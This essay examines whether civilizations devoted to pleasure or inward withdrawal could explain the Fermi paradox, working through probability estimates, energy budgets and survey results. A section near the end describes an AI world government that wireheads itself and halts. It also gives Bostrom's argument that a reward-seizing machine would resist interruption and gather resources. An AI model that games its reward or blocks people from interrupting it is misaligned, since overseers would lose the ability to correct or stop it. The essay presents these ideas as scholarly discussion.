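Smart's hypothesis is unusually specific for an explanation of alien silence, and he proposed ways to test it. One prediction is that the radar, radio and television signals leaking from a young civilization will always stop as it approaches transcension. Nobody has detected such leakage, so this prediction remains untested. The chance of detecting any may be tiny. If leakage lasts 300 years and a new civilization appears in the galaxy once every million years, the chance that any signal is passing Earth in a given year is 0.03 per cent. Leakage could also stop for a more ordinary reason. In Scientific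 American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, the astronomer Avi Loeb points out that cables and optical fibre have already replaced many of the broadcasts that once escaped into space.

Smart also expects planets with signs of life to be much rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the older civilizations would have already vanished, than farther out. Astronomers cannot yet test this, because they have not confirmed signs of life on any planet outside the solar system. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory will search nearby planets, while the ring would lie thousands of light-years away. Even if astronomers found a shortage, exploding stars might explain it, since they are more common toward the centre and might sterilize planets.

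The most distinctive test involves X-ray binaries, in which a black hole or neutron star pulls gas from a companion star and the gas becomes hot enough to emit X-rays. A civilization drawing energy from a black hole could look much the same, according to Centauri Dreams. Smart suggested looking for pairs in which the star is about 1,000 times as massive as the black hole, and reported that astronomers knew of none. If the star were like the Sun, the black hole would have about the mass of Jupiter and be less than six metres across. Collapsing stars do not leave black holes that light, so even one such pair would be very hard to explain. Astronomers still know of none; in Cygnus X-1, the star is only about twice as massive as its black hole. The lack of known pairs counts only mildly against Smart's hypothesis, because a black hole that was not pulling in gas would give off no X-rays.

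The later G-HAT survey looked for waste heat from civilizations that use much of the starlight in their galaxy and, Ivliev reports, found no obvious cases. We would expect that result if Smart's transcension hypothesis were true, but also if the galaxies contained no civilizations.

### Edited desires, safety and patience

Turning inward does not require black holes. In the post *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox*, Razib Khan (2010) imagined beings that can rewire their own minds. They retreat into virtual worlds and then change their goals, step by step, until there is no chance they will ever want to leave. This would answer the objection that most people refuse a life of artificial experience, because these beings could remove any dislike of the artificial. But they would first have to want to remove it, and a mind that cares about the real world has good reason not to. Khan's scenario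 works best if each change is too small to seem worth refusing. Khan himself thought the simplest explanation of the silence was that humans are the first technological species.

In Scientific American, Loeb suggests that an advanced civilization would turn inward for safety. It would build an "artificial heaven" and lose interest in everything outside, which would seem primitive, dangerous and boring by comparison. He compares its caution about space travel to people staying home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Like Smart, he presents the withdrawal as a success, the result of "technological prosperity and detachment." But his civilizations still consume energy, and thermodynamics requires them to produce waste, so Loeb suggests searching for their trash. A single well-insulated home would be far harder to spot than the galaxy-wide engineering that the G-HAT survey looked for.

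The aestivation hypothesis is named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested that early civilizations spread widely, secured their resources and went dormant to wait for the universe to get colder. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it should approach a minimum temperature about 10³⁰ times lower, and the same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Aestivation differs from the inward turn Smart describes because the civilizations expand first. Sandberg and colleagues say that aestivators who never expanded could exist but would not answer Fermi's question.

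Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) strongly object to the physics of waiting in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They accept that erasing a bit moves disorder elsewhere, but deny that it has to go into the background radiation. Wherever something hot sits near something cold, a machine can use the difference to erase bits, and it gains nothing by waiting. Waiting helps only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Until then, they argue, the cooling of the universe is one more reason to expand, since even cold, inert matter can be used to wall off and store some of the background radiation.

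## Why one exception would be enough

Hart's objection to explanations based on a lack of interest also applies to an inward turn, because to explain the paradox, every civilization would have to turn inward and none could change its mind. The inhabitants of his imaginary Vega III might have had no wish to visit Earth in 600,000 BC but felt differently a thousand years later, and their indifference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon IV or Sirius II. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) calls it a "monocultural fallacy" to apply a story that could be true of one culture to all of them. Its examples include civilizations that achieve transcendence and ones that become immersed in computer simulations.

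Ćirković treats the objection as a rule for choosing between explanations, which he calls non-exclusivity and credits to a 1983 review by the astronomer David Brin. If civilizations are diverse, we should prefer explanations that need few separate causes. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a dying star, could cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy, so a single event would account for many silent planets. Nuclear war or addiction to pleasure would have to arise separately on each planet. Anders Sandberg applies the same standard within each society, where every individual would have to conform.

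### The arithmetic of exceptions

Suppose *N* civilizations arise in the galaxy and each has a probability *q* of ever expanding, whatever the others do. The probability that none expands is (1 − *q*)^*N*.

| Civilizations | *q* = 1% | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

If pleasure has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each civilization, it would probably stop all of them if there were ten, but almost certainly not if there were a thousand. For even a 50 per cent chance that all thousand stay silent, the chance of stopping each one would have to be about 99.93 per cent.

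Wright and colleagues argue that anyone who saves such an explanation by assuming there are only a few civilizations has conceded Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare. They are mostly right, but pleasure could still matter in a galaxy with few civilizations. If there were ten, each with a 50 per cent chance of expanding, the chance that none would expand would be about 0.1 per cent. If pleasure cut each civilization's chance of expanding to 1 per cent, the chance that none would expand would rise to about 90 per cent.

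The chance of an exception also grows with time. Ćirković cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. If a civilization with that head start has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a group that expands in any given million years, its chance of never producing one is only about 15 per cent.

The problem grows beyond our galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models a universe in which each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching something that spreads by itself. The main example is the self-replicating probe, an uncrewed craft that builds copies from local material. Each launch starts a sphere that grows at a fixed speed while the universe expands around it. The share of galaxies the spheres have reached by now is 1 − e^(−*kλ*), where *λ* is the launch rate per galaxy and *k* combines the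 speed, the density of galaxies and the time available.

If probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, launches from one galaxy in a million would be enough for probes to fill half the universe by today. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of it. At close to the speed of light, launches from one galaxy in a billion would fill half. Unless most galaxies are uninhabited, pleasure would therefore have to keep the inhabitants of a vast number of galaxies from launching probes.

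Kipping also discusses a reply that could weaken every argument from silence. If expansion prevents new species from evolving wherever it reaches, we can only find ourselves in a place it has not reached, however common it is elsewhere. How much we can infer from the silence then depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. But this reply does not support the pleasure explanation, because it explains the silence while assuming that civilizations do expand.

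### A common cause

The multiplication above assumes that civilizations make their choices independently. A common cause would undermine that assumption, just as a gas leak could make a thousand people in a building fall asleep at once. Miller and Smart each propose a common cause. For Miller it is the reliance of evolved minds on fitness cues, and for Smart it is a law of cosmic development.

If *w* is the probability that such a law exists, the probability of silence becomes *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)^*N*. If *w* and *q* are both 1 per cent and there are a thousand civilizations, this is just over 1 per cent, about 230 times the figure without the law. Even an improbable common cause is therefore a much better explanation than a long run of coincidences.

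However, the law would have to work almost without exception. If it failed in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that a thousand civilizations would all stay silent would be 0.00004, the same as before. Smart calls exceptions "developmental failures", but his comparison with embryos doesn't hold, because a failed embryo usually dies, whereas a civilization that failed to turn inward would be free to fill the galaxy.

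A common cause could explain the silence, but so could the absence of almost anyone else. We can compare these hypotheses using Bayes' rule. We multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of silence if it is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. The starting probabilities here are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
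| Universal inward law | 1% | 1 | 2.0% |
| Almost no other civilizations | 50% | 1 | 98.0% |
| Many independent civilizations | 49% | 0.00004 | 0.004% |

The silence nearly eliminates the third hypothesis, many independent civilizations, but raises the probability of the inward law only from 1 to about 2 per cent. The law and rarity predict silence equally well, so the law remains one-fiftieth as probable as rarity. Someone who began with 1 per cent on rarity, 1 per cent on the law and 98 per cent on many independent civilizations would end up with about 50 per cent on the law.

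Supporters of the pleasure explanation therefore need evidence that civilizations are common, such as the ruins of several, or evidence for the law itself. Evidence for the law would have to come partly from the study of societies, but social scientists have almost totally ignored the subject, according to *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox* (Shkurko, 2024).

### The case for backups

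Even if every civilization sought bliss, some might expand to power or protect it. A star like the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, tens of trillions of times what humanity uses now, for some ten billion years, so a population with stable wants could live on one star for a very long time. A population that always wanted more would outgrow its star much sooner. Wright and colleagues note that humanity's energy supply has doubled in the past 30 years. At that rate, it would equal the Sun's entire output in roughly 1,350 years.

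A population that was satisfied with one star would still have to worry about losing it. Ivliev argues that sending backups is rational when *pV* > *c*. Here *p* is the probability per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilization living in only one place, and *V* is the value the civilization places on its long-term survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage. The share of its energy budget that a modest backup programme would use is *c*.

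Ivliev thinks *c* is tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. He imagines a civilization launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough for every star system within 100 light-years. That would take an average of 1.4 megawatts, roughly a ten-millionth of humanity's present energy supply. The programme would actually need more power, because this figure leaves out propulsion losses and the energy needed to slow down on arrival. Nobody has built a 10-kilogram machine that could set up an industry in another star system. But even if the programme took a thousand times as much energy, it would use only about a hundredth of 1 per cent of humanity's present supply.

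To compare the two sides of the inequality, a civilization must measure *V* in the same units as *c*. The inequality also assumes that a backup gives complete protection, although some catastrophes might reach the backup too, and that energy use is the only drawback. But a distant colony could become a rival, and Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-replicating probes might get out of control and infect the galaxy. Ivliev replies that a civilization could limit replication or send probes that do not replicate.

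The most doubtful assumption is that a civilization devoted to pleasure would care about the distant future. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a probe needs about 425 years to reach the nearest star. If the civilization values each year's pleasure 1 per cent less than the year before, it values a benefit at that distance at about 1.4 per cent of its full worth. That could still justify a programme that needs so few resources. At 5 per cent a year, the figure falls below a billionth, which is too little to justify launching the probe. The civilization must also care about somebody or something besides its present members, who will get no pleasure from an archive orbiting another star.

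According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues in a Russian article of May 2026 that civilizations will increasingly leave complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would give up galactic expansion if the motives for it were mainly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that an AI might refuse to build an empire but thinks it could still approve backups and scientific probes.

Popov and Ivliev disagree more about the AI's goals than about its rationality. An AI that cared only about its makers' present comfort could reasonably refuse to send anything, while one that cared about their survival could reasonably send probes. Popov's answer to the Fermi paradox works only if practically every civilization's AI has goals of the first kind, whereas Ivliev's argument needs only a few exceptions.

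### Machines that reward themselves

An AI could also wirehead itself. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that acts as a world government, finds a way to maximize its own reward without doing any useful work, and then halts. The robots it controls, including medical implants and transport, probably halt too or malfunction. Such a civilization would fall silent quickly, but any survivors would no longer have a ruler to keep them at home.

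The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine that had taken control of its own reward might still have plenty to do. If it wanted as much reward as possible over time, it would try to stop anyone interrupting the supply. It could build backup systems and defences, and then more computers to search for dangers it had missed. Suppose it already receives the maximum reward and has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year. It can expect about a million years of reward, and halving the risk would double that.

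Turchin and Denkenberger's machine halts because its only goal is to have its reward at the maximum now, while Bostrom's keeps working because its goal includes future reward. Olson (2016) notes in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that other researchers have described acquiring resources as one of the "basic drives" of a superintelligent AI, since resources help with almost any goal. If they are right, advanced machines share a drive that makes them behave alike, but it pushes them toward expansion.

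### Compulsion or plan

The pleasure explanation therefore has a problem whether pleasure is a compulsion or part of a plan. Compulsive users ignore the future and have no reason to build probes, but they also neglect their children and their machines, so less susceptible people can replace them within a few centuries. Users who plan can keep the arrangement going by maintaining their power supply and raising successors. But anyone who plans for another billion years of pleasure also has reason to establish a second home in case of war, exploding stars or the failure of their machines.

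A very cautious planner might avoid both problems. It could decide that colonies are more dangerous than the disasters they insure against, since a colony hundreds of light-years away could arm itself long before anybody at home found out. It might then concentrate on defending a single star. This is probably the most plausible form of lasting, quiet bliss. But other planners would have to reach the same judgement, even though the dangers of colonies and of staying put would vary between civilizations.

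A lasting world authority could stop dissenters from leaving its planet. It would have to stay alert for millions or billions of years, which means at least the authority could not be lost in pleasure. It would also control only its own species, so a thousand civilizations would need a thousand such authorities. A single authority over the whole galaxy would avoid this problem, but Kipping cites Duncan Forgan's argument that a common culture on that scale is contrived, given the galaxy's size and the finite speed of light.

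### Costly travel and failing colonies

If interstellar travel is harder than Ivliev thinks, fewer civilizations will attempt it. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), critics have cited the energy that travel requires against both Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler, who replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes. Physical obstacles satisfy non-exclusivity better than psychological ones do, because they are the same for every civilization. They could also work together with pleasure, though the more they limit expansion, the less pleasure has to explain. If they cut the share of expanding civilizations from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chance that none of a thousand civilizations expanded would rise from 0.00004 to 0.90.

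Wright and colleagues point out that human spacecraft are already leaving the solar system, fast enough to cover the distance to the nearest stars in roughly 100,000 years. The spacecraft will lose power long before then, but they show that a slow crossing breaks no physical law.

Expansion might also begin and then fail. Geoffrey Landis suggested in 1998 that it could percolate through the galaxy, leaving large empty regions where colonies had stopped sending ships. Colonies might stop because they succumb to pleasure. Suppose every active colony founds three others, and 70 per cent of new colonies succumb before founding any. Each active colony then leaves an average of 0.9 active successors, and the expansion eventually dies out. If only 60 per cent succumb, the average is 1.2, and the expansion can continue.

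This is a serious reply to the claim that one exception is enough, because the exception's descendants may give in to pleasure. The reply is weaker for machines. Colonies that resist pleasure would found most of the later colonies, and a self-replicating probe need not have a taste for pleasure at all. Kipping makes a similar point about habitability, which could hold back settlers looking for pleasant planets but should matter less to probes.

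Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so that civilizations either collapse or learn to grow slowly. Contented aliens might well prefer slow growth. But even slow growth could fill the galaxy quickly relative to its age. If the number of settled star systems grew by only one ten-thousandth of 1 per cent a year, it would go from one to 100 billion in about 25 million years. To explain the paradox, growth would have to stop altogether or reverse often enough to cancel its gains. Wright and colleagues argue that many explanations based on sustainability also commit the monocultural fallacy.

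### Waste heat and faint expansion

If a civilization surrounded a star with collectors and used the captured light, its waste heat would make the collectors glow in the infrared. Wright and colleagues estimate that a civilization using more than a few per cent of the energy available to it would detectably change the mid-infrared brightness of its planet, star or galaxy. The G-HAT survey found no obvious cases, which is evidence against civilizations that use much of the starlight in their galaxies, including any that built pleasure machines around most of the stars.

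The survey does not rule out a civilization that has enclosed a million stars. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 3 per cent of the starlight is the output of about 3 billion average stars, far more than such a civilization would have enclosed. Astronomers could detect individual enclosed stars closer to home. Calculations from 1966 and 1979 showed that the instruments of the time could have found a fully enclosed star several hundred parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) away.

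Expansion could also be too faint to notice. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that artificial intelligences would spread out thinly, communicate only with one another and avoid visible activity as a waste of resources. Ivliev expects small probes that hibernate for long periods and use little power. Such machines would still give off waste heat, but not much. This answer to the Fermi paradox, however, abandons the claim that pleasure kept everybody at home. It also requires every expanding civilization to stay below the limits of detection, which is the same demand for uniformity that Hart rejected.

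Astronomers can look for such probes in the solar system. Much of it remains unsearched, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), which describes AI models that have already found debris from human missions in orbital images of the Moon. The same images might contain an alien probe. Finding one would show that at least one civilization had sent out probes, even if it later lost itself in bliss.
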